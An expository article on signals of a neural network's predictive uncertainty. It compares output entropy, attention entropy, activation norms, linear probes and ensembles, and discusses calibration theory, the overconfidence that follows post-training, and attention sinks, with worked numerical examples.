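# Attention entropy, activation norms and ensemble disagreement as signals of a neural network's predictive uncertainty

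## Predictions, losses and the signals that might reveal confidence

A neural network's predictive uncertainty is how likely its prediction is to be wrong, and how badly. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers set by training it on examples. It still makes mistakes after training, and a user who could spot the likely ones in advance could check those answers by hand, pass the question to a stronger system, or leave the answer unused. Researchers therefore look for quantities that can be computed while the network runs and that rise when an error is likely. The probabilities in the output are the obvious candidate. Others come from inside the network, such as how widely its attention spreads and how long its internal vectors are, or from comparing several networks trained separately for the same task.

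The networks discussed here are classifiers and language models. A classifier picks one label from a fixed set, such as the ten digits. A language model does much the same when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, but it chooses from a far larger set. To produce a whole answer, it repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### From a hidden vector to probabilities

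Both kinds of network first turn the input into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and then compute from it one score for every possible answer. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest probability the softmax produces is the output confidence, or maximum softmax probability. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point to this as a source of classifiers' confident errors.

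Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the inside of a transformer as a running sum. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an embedding that represents the token. Every layer adds its output to this vector, and after the last layer a matrix turns it into logits for the next token.

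Information passes between positions only through the attention heads, small units of which each layer has several. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one. The weights come out of a softmax, so they are positive and sum to one. The head then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the mixture to the stream. Attention entropy measures how widely the weights $a_1, a_2, \dots$ spread:

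$$H(a) = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

The entropy is zero when all the weight is on one position, and $\log 8$, about 2.08, when the weight is spread equally over eight positions (logarithms here and below are natural). Translation systems often have heads that attend to the source sentence instead of earlier output, and for these the same formula applies to the weights on the source words.

The activation norm is the length of a hidden vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Just before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the final vector to a standard size, a step that Elhage and colleagues leave out of their account for simplicity. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of uncertainty methods, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, that this normalisation discards the length. Doubling the final vector therefore leaves every output probability unchanged,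 so the final norm cannot be worked out from the probabilities alone. Whether the norm is related to errors has to be tested empirically.

### Entropy before the answer, loss after it

Suppose a language model has to continue the text "The sky this morning is", and suppose its vocabulary has only three words.

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 1.95 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
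| grey | 0.69 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| pink | 0.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually follows, so the lower that probability, the larger the loss. The predictive entropy is the average of the loss column, weighted by the probability column, and comes to 0.80. We can compute the entropy before we know the next word, but the loss depends on which word follows and will be 0.36, 1.61 or 2.30.

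Entropy is thus a forecast of the loss, and it is right on average only if the stated probabilities are right. If, over many such mornings, the next word is "clear" half the time, "grey" 30% of the time and "pink" 20%, the average loss is 1.12, while the entropy is still 0.80. A model that stated 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have an average loss and an entropy of 1.03. No other stated probabilities would give a lower average loss, which makes this loss a proper scoring rule. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) takes the entropy forecast as the baseline that any other loss predictor has to beat.

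Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated network makes predictions with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, stress that a network can be accurate but badly calibrated, or the reverse. In an example of bad calibration from Hendrycks and Gimpel, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 86% on the digits it got wrong and 91% on images of random noise.

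Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Data uncertainty (aleatoric) comes from noise or ambiguity in the answers themselves, as with a coin toss. Model uncertainty (epistemic) comes from gaps that more training data could fill. The 0.70 in the table might arise because the sky really does vary or because the model has seen too few texts about mornings, and the entropy is 0.80 in both cases. Comparing the predictions of two networks can distinguish these cases. Suppose their average prediction on a yes-or-no question is even odds. The networks agree if both give even odds, but disagree if one gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. Users of ensembles interpret that disagreement as model uncertainty.

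The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the available information. Liang and colleagues repeat an example in which two classes overlap on one feature but separate once a second is measured, so the apparent noise was due to a missing measurement.

### Three things a signal might predict

Studies of uncertainty signals score them against different targets, and a good result on one target does not carry over to another.

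Per-token loss is the easiest target to obtain, since any ordinary text supplies the true next token at every position. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, uses it on Wikipedia text and describes it as a deliberately narrow measure, not one of sound reasoning or truth.

The most common target for language models is the correctness of a whole answer. Liang and colleagues found it in 146 of the 159 papers they surveyed. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, predicts whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks will pass. Other studies need a rule for deciding what counts as correct, because a program that demands an exact match would treat "10 cents" and "$0.10" as different answers.

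This target is also ambiguous, because a signal may identify hard questions or wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests both in models that run the same layers repeatedly. When answers to different questions are compared, hidden states from early in the reasoning add little to a baseline that includes question difficulty. They still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

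Human quality ratings are the third target. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, had professional translators rate machine translations from 0 to 100, with at least three raters per sentence. A graded scale suits translation because few outputs are simply right or wrong. Raters also penalize grammatical translations that get the meaning wrong. For example, one Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika was translated as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri."

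The targets do not always match in practice. Fomicheva and colleagues show two translations with ratings of 62 and 1. The average log-probability per token was -0.50 for the first and -0.48 for the second, so by this measure the system was slightly more confident in the worse translation. High probabilities on common function words had offset low ones on the words that carried the meaning. Token loss and answer correctness can also differ. A model that favours "10 cents" incurs a high loss on a text that reads "$0.10", though its answer is right. A single wrong digit in a long calculation barely changes the average token loss but makes the result wrong. On a question of opinion, next-token entropy may be high only because the same view can be phrased in many ways.

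### Two meanings of "linear readout"

A linear readout is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, with the weights fitted to predict loss or error. The term is used for two rather different procedures.

In one of them, the researcher computes a handful of numbers by formula and fits a regression on those:

$$s = b + w_1 \cdot \text{confidence} + w_2 \cdot \text{attention entropy} + w_3 \cdot \text{norm}$$

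Attention Head Entropy, a method that Liang and colleagues survey, uses this procedure with one entropy per attention head as input. In the other procedure, the features are the raw entries of a hidden vector $h$, and the readout $s = w^\top h + b$ is a linear probe. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, $h$ has 768 entries, so the probe has 769 fitted parameters.

In one study, Carmichael first regresses the loss on two scalars, output confidence and activation norm. He then trains a probe on the full activation vector to predict whether each token's loss will be higher or lower than the regression predicts.

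A linear probe need not capture everything the scalars offer, even though the norm is a function of the same vector that the probe reads. The vectors (3, 4) and (-3, -4) both have length 5, and the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has length 0. A weighted sum that gives 5 at both ends must also give 5 in the middle, so it cannot match the norm at all three points. Output entropy has the same problem. With two possible answers whose logits differ by 4, the entropy is 0.09, whichever answer leads. Halfway between those two cases the logits are equal and the entropy is 0.69. Real activations occupy only part of the space, so a linear probe may happen to approximate either quantity on them, but this needs checking. Attention entropy is even harder to recover, because the residual stream holds a head's mixture summed with everything else, and many different sets of attention weights can produce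 the same sum.

So a probe that outperforms the norm might still improve if the norm were added to it. To find out, one has to refit the probe with the norm as an extra feature.

### Measuring how well a signal works

Correlation is the usual measure when the target is a number. Pearson correlation runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. Spearman correlation first replaces each value with its rank, so it measures only how consistently the two quantities rise together. If a signal takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 while the loss takes the values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.82.

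Both depend on how much the target varies. In the study by Fomicheva and colleagues, average log-probability had a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.647 for Romanian to English but only 0.208 for English to German. They attributed the low figure mainly to how little the German translations varied in quality, since nearly all of them were good.

Partial correlation measures how strongly a signal is related to the loss after accounting for other variables, called controls. To compute it, one predicts the signal and the loss separately from the controls, then correlates the two sets of residuals. The result depends on the controls, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which were used. On the small GPT-2, Carmichael's probe had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with per-token loss. This fell to 0.289 after controlling for output confidence and activation norm, and to 0.211 after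 adding the entropy of the output distribution as a third control.

For a yes-or-no target such as correctness, most studies report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a correct answer, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reached 0.881, but prompt length alone reached 0.657, so the baseline for the probe is 0.657 rather than 0.5.

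AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs, whereas calibration depends on the score's values. The overconfident digit classifier had an AUROC of 97% because its errors, though confident, usually ranked below its correct answers. Conversely, a score that equals the network's overall accuracy on every input has no calibration error but can't separate correct answers from errors. AUROC can also make a signal look better than it is when errors are rare. The digit classifier erred on 1.69% of images, and its area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account false alarms among the flagged cases, was 48%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

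Of the measures of an uncertainty signal, the error rate at a fixed rate of abstention is closest to actual use. Suppose a network answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and its operator withholds the 200 answers with the worst uncertainty scores. A useless signal removes about 20 of the errors, so the error rate among the remaining 800 answers stays at about 10%. A signal that places 60 of the errors among the 200 withheld answers reduces the rate to 5%. This comparison applies only to the chosen abstention rate, since the signal that performs better when 20% of answers are withheld may perform worse when 5% are withheld.

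### Five views

Researchers disagree about where the useful signal lies, and the positions come down to five.

1. Output probabilities suffice: the entropy of a well-trained network is already a good forecast of its loss, and any signal that beats it exposes a fault in the probabilities.
2. Attention entropy helps, because widely spread attention marks inputs in which no single earlier or source word settles the prediction.
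3. Activation norms help, because the length of a hidden vector carries evidence about reliability that normalisation removes before the network computes its probabilities.
4. A linear readout must be trained on the hidden states, because the information about errors lies along directions that no ready-made formula picks out.
5. Several models must be compared, because one network's output cannot separate a question that is open by nature from one on which the training data left the network free to go either way.

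## The case that output probabilities are enough

The view that output probabilities suffice starts from an identity about the loss. Suppose the possible answers to some input have true probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots$ and the network outputs $p_1, p_2, \dots$ instead. The loss is then $-\log p_i$ with probability $q_i$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_i q_i \log q_i$ splits the expected loss into two parts:

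$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i q_i \log q_i}_{\text{entropy of the true answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}}_{\text{divergence of } p \text{ from } q}$$

The entropy of the true answers is the data uncertainty, which no network can remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra expected loss when the network's probabilities $q$ differ from the true probabilities $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ equals $q$. In that case the expected loss equals the predictive entropy. The remaining variation in the loss comes from which answer occurs, and no signal computed from the input can predict that.

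In the weather example, the average loss of 1.12 consists of 1.03 of entropy and 0.09 of divergence. The model's entropy forecast of 0.80 was 0.32 below the average loss, a gap much larger than the divergence. This is typical when the errors in the probabilities are small. If the true probabilities were halfway between their actual values and the stated ones, the gap would halve to 0.16, while the divergence would drop to about a quarter, 0.02. Training works by reducing the loss, and small errors in the probabilities add little to it, so training does little to correct them, even where they noticeably distort the entropy forecast.

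There is still a good argument that training should make the probabilities roughly match the model's accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a language model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. If these are yes-or-no questions, lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should already have found such a simple improvement. They prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. They assume that training finds every easily learned adjustment, and offer only partial theoretical support for this.

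### Self-entropy and its rivals

Gollakota and colleagues call the entropy forecast the self-entropy predictor and ask when another forecast can beat it. They work with yes-or-no questions, where the answer $y$ is 1 or 0 and the network outputs $p$, its probability that $y$ is 1. Self-entropy is then

$$H(p) = p\,\ell(1,p) + (1-p)\,\ell(0,p)$$

Here $\ell(y,p)$ can be any proper loss. For the squared loss $(y-p)^2$, the formula reduces to $p(1-p)$.

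The rivals are loss predictors, functions that someone fits to the network's past losses. Gollakota and colleagues sort them by the information they receive:

- A prediction-only loss predictor receives just $p$. Self-entropy is one example.
- An input-aware loss predictor also receives the features of the input.
- A representation-aware loss predictor receives, in addition, some representation of the input. The representation is internal if the network computes it on the way to $p$, and external otherwise.

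Attention entropy, activation norms and hidden states are internal representations under this definition, while the predictions of separately trained networks are external. The network computes its internal representations from the input, so they contain no information that the input lacks. They can still help a small loss predictor that could not compute them from the input. An external representation may contain new information. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a network trained on X-rays but also has doctors' observations and the patients' histories.

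The advantage of a loss predictor $LP$ is the amount by which its squared error is lower than that of self-entropy:

$$\text{adv}(LP) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - H(p))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - LP)^2\big]$$

### Two groups with the same output

Suppose a network outputs a 0.8 probability of "yes" for every member of two equally large groups. The answer is "yes" for 95% of group A and 65% of group B. The squared loss is 0.04 for each "yes" and 0.64 for each "no".

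| Group | Output | True rate | Self-entropy forecast | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Across the two groups together, the network is perfectly calibrated and the self-entropy forecast is right on average. A loss predictor that uses only the network's prediction receives 0.8 every time, so it can't improve on a forecast of 0.16. A signal that separates the groups allows forecasts of 0.07 and 0.25. Each differs from 0.16 by 0.09, so the signal lowers the mean squared error by $0.09^2 = 0.0081$. This is 14% of the self-entropy forecast's error of 0.0576. The remaining error comes from chance in the individual answers.

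The same signal could be used to correct the network's outputs. Changing the output to 0.95 in group A and 0.65 in group B would lower the average loss from 0.16 to 0.1375. Self-entropy would then correctly forecast losses of 0.0475 in group A and 0.2275 in group B, so the signal would no longer improve the forecast.

Multicalibration is stricter than calibration because it requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within each of many groups, which may overlap. The original network in the example is calibrated but not multicalibrated with respect to A and B.

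### Why a better loss forecast exposes a calibration fault

Gollakota and colleagues prove that this link between loss prediction and repair holds in general. They measure multicalibration with weight functions $c$, which take values between -1 and 1 and may use whatever information the loss predictor has. The multicalibration error, $\text{MCE}$, is the largest value of $|\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,c]|$ over a chosen class of weight functions. It is zero if the network's errors average out under every weighting in the class. For a class $\mathcal{F}$ of loss predictors, their Theorem 4.1 is

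$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{LP \in \mathcal{F}} \text{adv}(LP) \;\le\; \text{MCE}(\mathcal{C}, p) \;\le\; \sqrt{\max_{LP \in \mathcal{F}'} \text{adv}(LP)}$$

The class $\mathcal{C}$ contains one weight function, $(f - H(p))\,H'(p)$, for each loss predictor $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. The class $\mathcal{F}'$ contains the members of $\mathcal{F}$ and versions of them shifted towards or away from self-entropy.

The proof depends on a property of proper losses for yes-or-no questions:

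$$\ell(y,p) = H(p) + (y-p)\,H'(p)$$

where $H'(p)$ is the slope of $H$ and equals $\ell(1,p) - \ell(0,p)$. The error of the self-entropy forecast is therefore $(y-p)H'(p)$, the network's own prediction error multiplied by a factor that depends only on $p$. Now let $\delta$ be the difference between a loss predictor's forecast and self-entropy. Expanding the squares in the definition of advantage gives

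$$\text{adv}(LP) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta H'(p)(y-p)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2\big] \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta H'(p)(y-p)\big]$$

If the advantage is $\alpha$, the average product of the weight function $\delta H'(p)$ and the prediction error $y-p$ is at least $\alpha/2$ (their Lemma 4.4). The disagreement between the two forecasts therefore shows where the network's probabilities are too high or too low. Earlier work on multicalibration showed how to use such a weight function to reduce the network's squared loss.

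Lemma 4.5 covers the opposite direction. If some $\delta$ between -1 and 1 gives $\mathbb{E}[\delta H'(p)(y-p)] = \beta > 0$, then adding $\beta\delta$ to self-entropy produces a loss predictor with an advantage of at least $\beta^2$. In the two-group example, let $\delta$ be -1 in group A and +1 in group B. The slope of $H$ at 0.8 is -0.6 and the output is off by 0.15 in each group, so $\beta$ is $0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.09$. Adding $\beta\delta$ to self-entropy then gives loss forecasts of 0.07 for group A and 0.25 for group B, with an advantage of 0.0081, as before.

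An internal signal can therefore beat self-entropy only where the network is miscalibrated in a way that the signal exposes. The same holds for a second output trained to predict the network's loss. But someone who favours training a readout on hidden states can accept all of this, because the theorem doesn't establish that any particular network is well calibrated. It shows that finding a useful internal signal is nearly the same task as finding a fault in the output probabilities, and searching the hidden states may be a good way to do both.

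### Experiments on tabular data, and a blind spot

Gollakota and colleagues tested the correspondence on two tabular datasets, one on credit default and one on bank marketing. They used features such as occupation, education and gender to define 13 subgroups in the first and 15 in the second, and took the worst calibration error in any subgroup as the multicalibration error. They trained six kinds of base model, from naive Bayes to small neural networks, and four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictor's advantage grew with the base model's multicalibration error. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, a neural loss predictor gained almost nothing, even within subgroups. All the loss predictors were input-aware, but none received hidden states, so the experiments don't show how much a language model's activations might add.

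A loss predictor can also fail to beat self-entropy when the network is badly calibrated. If a network outputs 0.5 for everything, its squared loss is 0.25 whatever the answer, which is exactly what self-entropy predicts. Suppose the true rates in two equal groups are 0.65 and 0.35. The outputs are off by 0.15, as in the earlier example, and correcting them would again reduce the average loss by 0.0225. But telling the groups apart doesn't improve the loss forecast. Gollakota and colleagues call such points, where $H'(p)$ is zero, blind spots. They suggest auditing a network with several proper losses that have different blind spots.

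Calibration faults distort the entropy forecast more away from the blind spot. Overconfidence near certainty is especially damaging because, with log loss, the size of the slope grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. For example, a network that states 99% confidence on yes-or-no questions but is right 94% of the time has an entropy forecast of 0.056, while its average loss is 0.286, about five times as high.

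### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to yes-or-no predictions with a loss between 0 and 1. Gollakota and colleagues note that log loss, which has no upper limit, requires extra care and restrictions on the predicted probabilities. Part of the argument carries over to a language model choosing among many tokens. If $y_i$ is 1 for the token that occurs and 0 for the others, the error of the entropy forecast is $\sum_i (y_i - p_i)(-\log p_i)$, which again depends on the gaps between outcomes and predicted probabilities. When the model spreads probability equally over all tokens, this error is zero whichever token occurs, so it cannot reveal that the probabilities are wrong.

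The bounds are also loose, so the gain from an internal signal on a real network could lie anywhere in a wide range. For example, a multicalibration error of 0.01 means the best loss predictor in $\mathcal{F}$ has an advantage of at most 0.02, and the best in $\mathcal{F}'$ has an advantage of at least 0.0001.

A signal that reduces squared error only slightly can still be useful in practice. In the two-group example, a network that always answers "yes" is wrong 20% of the time. If its operator wants to withhold half the answers, the output can't help choose which, because it is 0.8 for all of them. A signal that identifies the groups lets the operator withhold group B, which reduces the error rate among the remaining answers to 5%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibration methods that only rescale confidence,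 such as by raising or lowering all of it together, rarely change the ranking of a network's answers. They found that only calibrators with access to richer features improved the ranking meaningfully.

So the strength of the case for output probabilities depends on how well calibrated actual networks are, both overall and within groups.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Language models go through at least two stages of training. Pretraining on a large body of text with log loss produces a base model. Post-training, which often uses objectives other than log loss, then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

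Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on open-ended questions by drawing 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Grouping keeps differences in wording from affecting the confidence, but the method requires many runs per question. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answering style, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters.

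Base models were no longer well calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. On school-level problems they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted poor calibration in this case, since their argument for calibration requires that a model can predict the distribution of its own final answers before it starts to write, and long reasoning makes that hard.

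Post-training usually makes models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measured expected calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The tuned models in the table below received each question in the usual chat format.

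| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

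Every tuned model was more accurate and worse calibrated than its base version. Tuning itself raised calibration error by an average of 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models how likely a given answer was to be correct, the models were also more confident if the answer appeared as their own reply than if the user had supplied it. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports worse calibration after tuning in every language it covers. All of these models are open-weight, and the larger proprietary models of 2026 may behave differently.

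Calibration seems to depend on the training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one fine-tuned on example conversations with log loss, and one that then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. The preference-trained version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This would be expected if calibration comes from minimising a proper loss, but the comparison covers only one family of models. The way benchmarks are scored may also contribute to miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks reward confident guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

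The entropy forecast has another difficulty in long texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had base models continue passages for up to 1,024 tokens and compared the entropy at each step with the models' loss on the human-written continuations. The loss stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising. On prose, models of up to about 70 billion parameters had nearly the same problem as small ones. This shows that a model's own earlier output can raise its entropy, but not that entropy is a bad forecast on human writing, because the entropy and the loss come from different texts. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy but raised the loss on human text, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy.

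### Repairing the output, with and without internal signals

Some of the overconfidence is easy to remove without looking inside the network. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, which an engineer fits on questions with known answers. In Gollakota and colleagues' terms, it is a prediction-only correction. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by the average probability of its answer's tokens. Temperature scaling cut the model's calibration error from 0.173 to 0.023 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

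Their own method uses internal signals. They trained a linear map from the tuned model's final hidden states to those of its base version, then passed the result through the base model's output layer to get a new confidence. Training the map did not require knowing which answers were correct. On MMLU, the method's calibration error was 0.034, about the same as the 0.031 from temperature scaling, but the mean squared error of its confidence was 0.150, compared with 0.202 for temperature scaling. Two scores with similar calibration can differ this much only if one is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The hidden states therefore contained usable information that rescaling the tuned model's output did not recover. Running the answer through the base model itself gave a mean squared error of 0.147, so the base model's output probabilities already provided most of that benefit.

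### Opposite errors that cancel

Good overall calibration in base models doesn't imply multicalibration. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for regions of inputs where a model is systematically over- or underconfident, without choosing the groups in advance. They trained a map that places inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged the errors of neighbouring inputs. They tested twelve base models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset pairs, the calibration error in the worse of the two regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region contained 41% of the test examples on average, so the miscalibration was not confined to rare inputs.

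In several model families, calibration varied more between regions in larger models. Correcting confidence region by region reduced the error in miscalibrated regions more reliably than temperature scaling did. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead averaged over neighbours in the raw hidden states, they mostly recovered the model's general overconfidence and missed the opposing errors. Internal states may therefore help little without a readout trained to pick out the relevant differences.

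Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) give a case that closely resembles groups A and B in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They studied a separate score, already calibrated by topic, for the reliability of Qwen3-8B's answers. Among computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and the accuracy 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest, although the average scores of these two sets of answers differed by less than one percentage point.

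Fedorova and colleagues then calibrated the score within groups defined by both topic and such features of the reasoning. This reduced its mean squared error on new questions by 4.5% to 15.0% across four datasets, compared with calibration by topic alone. The features came from the text the model wrote before its answer, so the improvement didn't require attention weights or activations.

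## The case for attention entropy

The case for attention entropy rests on the idea that a confident network concentrates its attention on a few positions. When a translation system writes "dog" and the German source contains "Hund", nearly all the attention weight can go to "Hund". If the weight is spread over the whole sentence instead, perhaps no single source word determines the output word. In *Confidence through Attention*, Rikters and Fishel (2017) treated strong links between one or two words on each side as a sign of confidence, and weak or dispersed links as a sign of doubt. They also warned that a confident system can still be wrong.

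Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, explain how the output probabilities could miss this doubt. The decoder, which writes the translation, receives only the weighted average of the source words' vectors, not the attention weights. If two words get half the weight each, the decoder receives the midpoint of their vectors and may still make a confident prediction from it. Kumar and Sarawagi therefore expected worse calibration where attention spreads widely. In the terms of Gollakota and colleagues, attention entropy would then identify a group of inputs on which the network is miscalibrated, as a signal must to beat the entropy forecast.

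### From attention weights to one number

The entropy of $N$ attention weights can be at most $\log N$, so it tends to grow as the text gets longer. Dividing by that maximum gives a number between 0 and 1:

$$H_{\text{norm}}(a) = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \log a_j}{\log N}$$

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) by default divides attention entropy by the logarithm of the context length. The resulting normalised entropy depends on the length of the context as well as on how widely a head spreads its weight. A head that spreads its weight equally over ten positions has a raw entropy of 2.30 in any context, but its normalised entropy is 1 if those ten positions are the whole context and 0.33 if the context has 1,000. In the paper's data, low-entropy tokens attended slightly further back in the text than high-entropy ones under the normalised measure, but less far back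 under the raw one. Under both measures, low-entropy tokens concentrated the same share of attention on fewer positions.

Averaging the entropies of a transformer's attention heads can give a different result from averaging their weights and then computing the entropy. Suppose one head always attends to token A and another always attends to token B. Each head has an entropy of 0, so the average of their entropies is 0. Averaging the weights first gives each token a weight of one half, for an entropy of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The entropy of the averaged weights is never lower than the average of the heads' entropies, and the gap between them measures how much the heads differ. A high value may therefore come from heads that do different fixed jobs rather than from uncertainty. Li and colleagues average the weights first. Kumar and Sarawagi left the one transformer in their study out of their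 attention analysis because it was unclear how to measure attention uncertainty with several heads.

The researcher also has to choose a layer. Li and colleagues use layer 20 of Qwen3-8B-Base for most of their analysis and caution that other layers may rank the tokens differently. Early layers often respond to wording and word position, while late layers can specialise in the format of the answer.

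Finally, measuring attention entropy requires choosing a token position. A transformer predicts the next token from the last token already in the text, so the relevant attention weights are the ones at that last token. The model computes the new token's own attention weights only after choosing that token and processing it as input. Scoring a whole answer requires combining the entropies of many tokens, and a plain average can hide one uncertain name among many easily predicted words.

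### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a position that carries little information and is often the first token of the text. Suppose a head gives the first of four tokens a weight of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other three. The first token contributes 0.095 to the entropy and the others contribute 0.340 in total. Dividing the sum, 0.435, by $\ln 4$ gives a normalised entropy of 0.31, which looks like focused attention. If we drop the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to one, each is a third and the normalised entropy is 1, the maximum.

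| Weights on the four tokens | Normalised entropy | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

Outside the sink, one of the heads in the first two rows spreads its attention completely and the other focuses it completely, but with the sink included, their entropies differ by only 0.08. The sink can even reverse the order. The head in the last row attends to only one token besides the sink, yet it has a higher entropy than the head in the first row because less of its weight goes to the sink. Unless the researcher removes the sink, attention entropy may mostly measure how much weight goes to it.

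Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, discarded the 5% of source tokens that most often drew attention above a threshold, because heads in their summarisation models often attended to full stops and end-of-sentence markers. Li and colleagues test a variant that keeps only the largest weights and another that keeps only the first 256 positions, but neither removes a sink at the first token. However, removing the sink would discard its share of the attention, which might itself be informative.

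### Translation quality and calibration

Rikters and Fishel worked with recurrent translation systems, which have a single set of attention weights over the source sentence, so they had no heads to combine. Their confidence score is the sum of three penalties. One is the attention entropy of each output word over the source words, and another is the same measure taken from the source side. The third concerns coverage. If a source word receives total attention $c$ over the whole translation, its penalty is $-\log(1+(1-c)^2)$. This is 0 when $c$ is 1, -0.49 when $c$ is 0.2 and -1.18 when $c$ is 2.5. Scores nearer zero mean more confidence. (The entropy formula as printed gives positive numbers, but the worked examples show that the entropies count against the translation.)

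In one of those examples, the translation of a sentence about traffic accidents in Latvia was about the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue" and scored -5.85. A good translation of a sentence about a kind man with a big heart scored -2.02.

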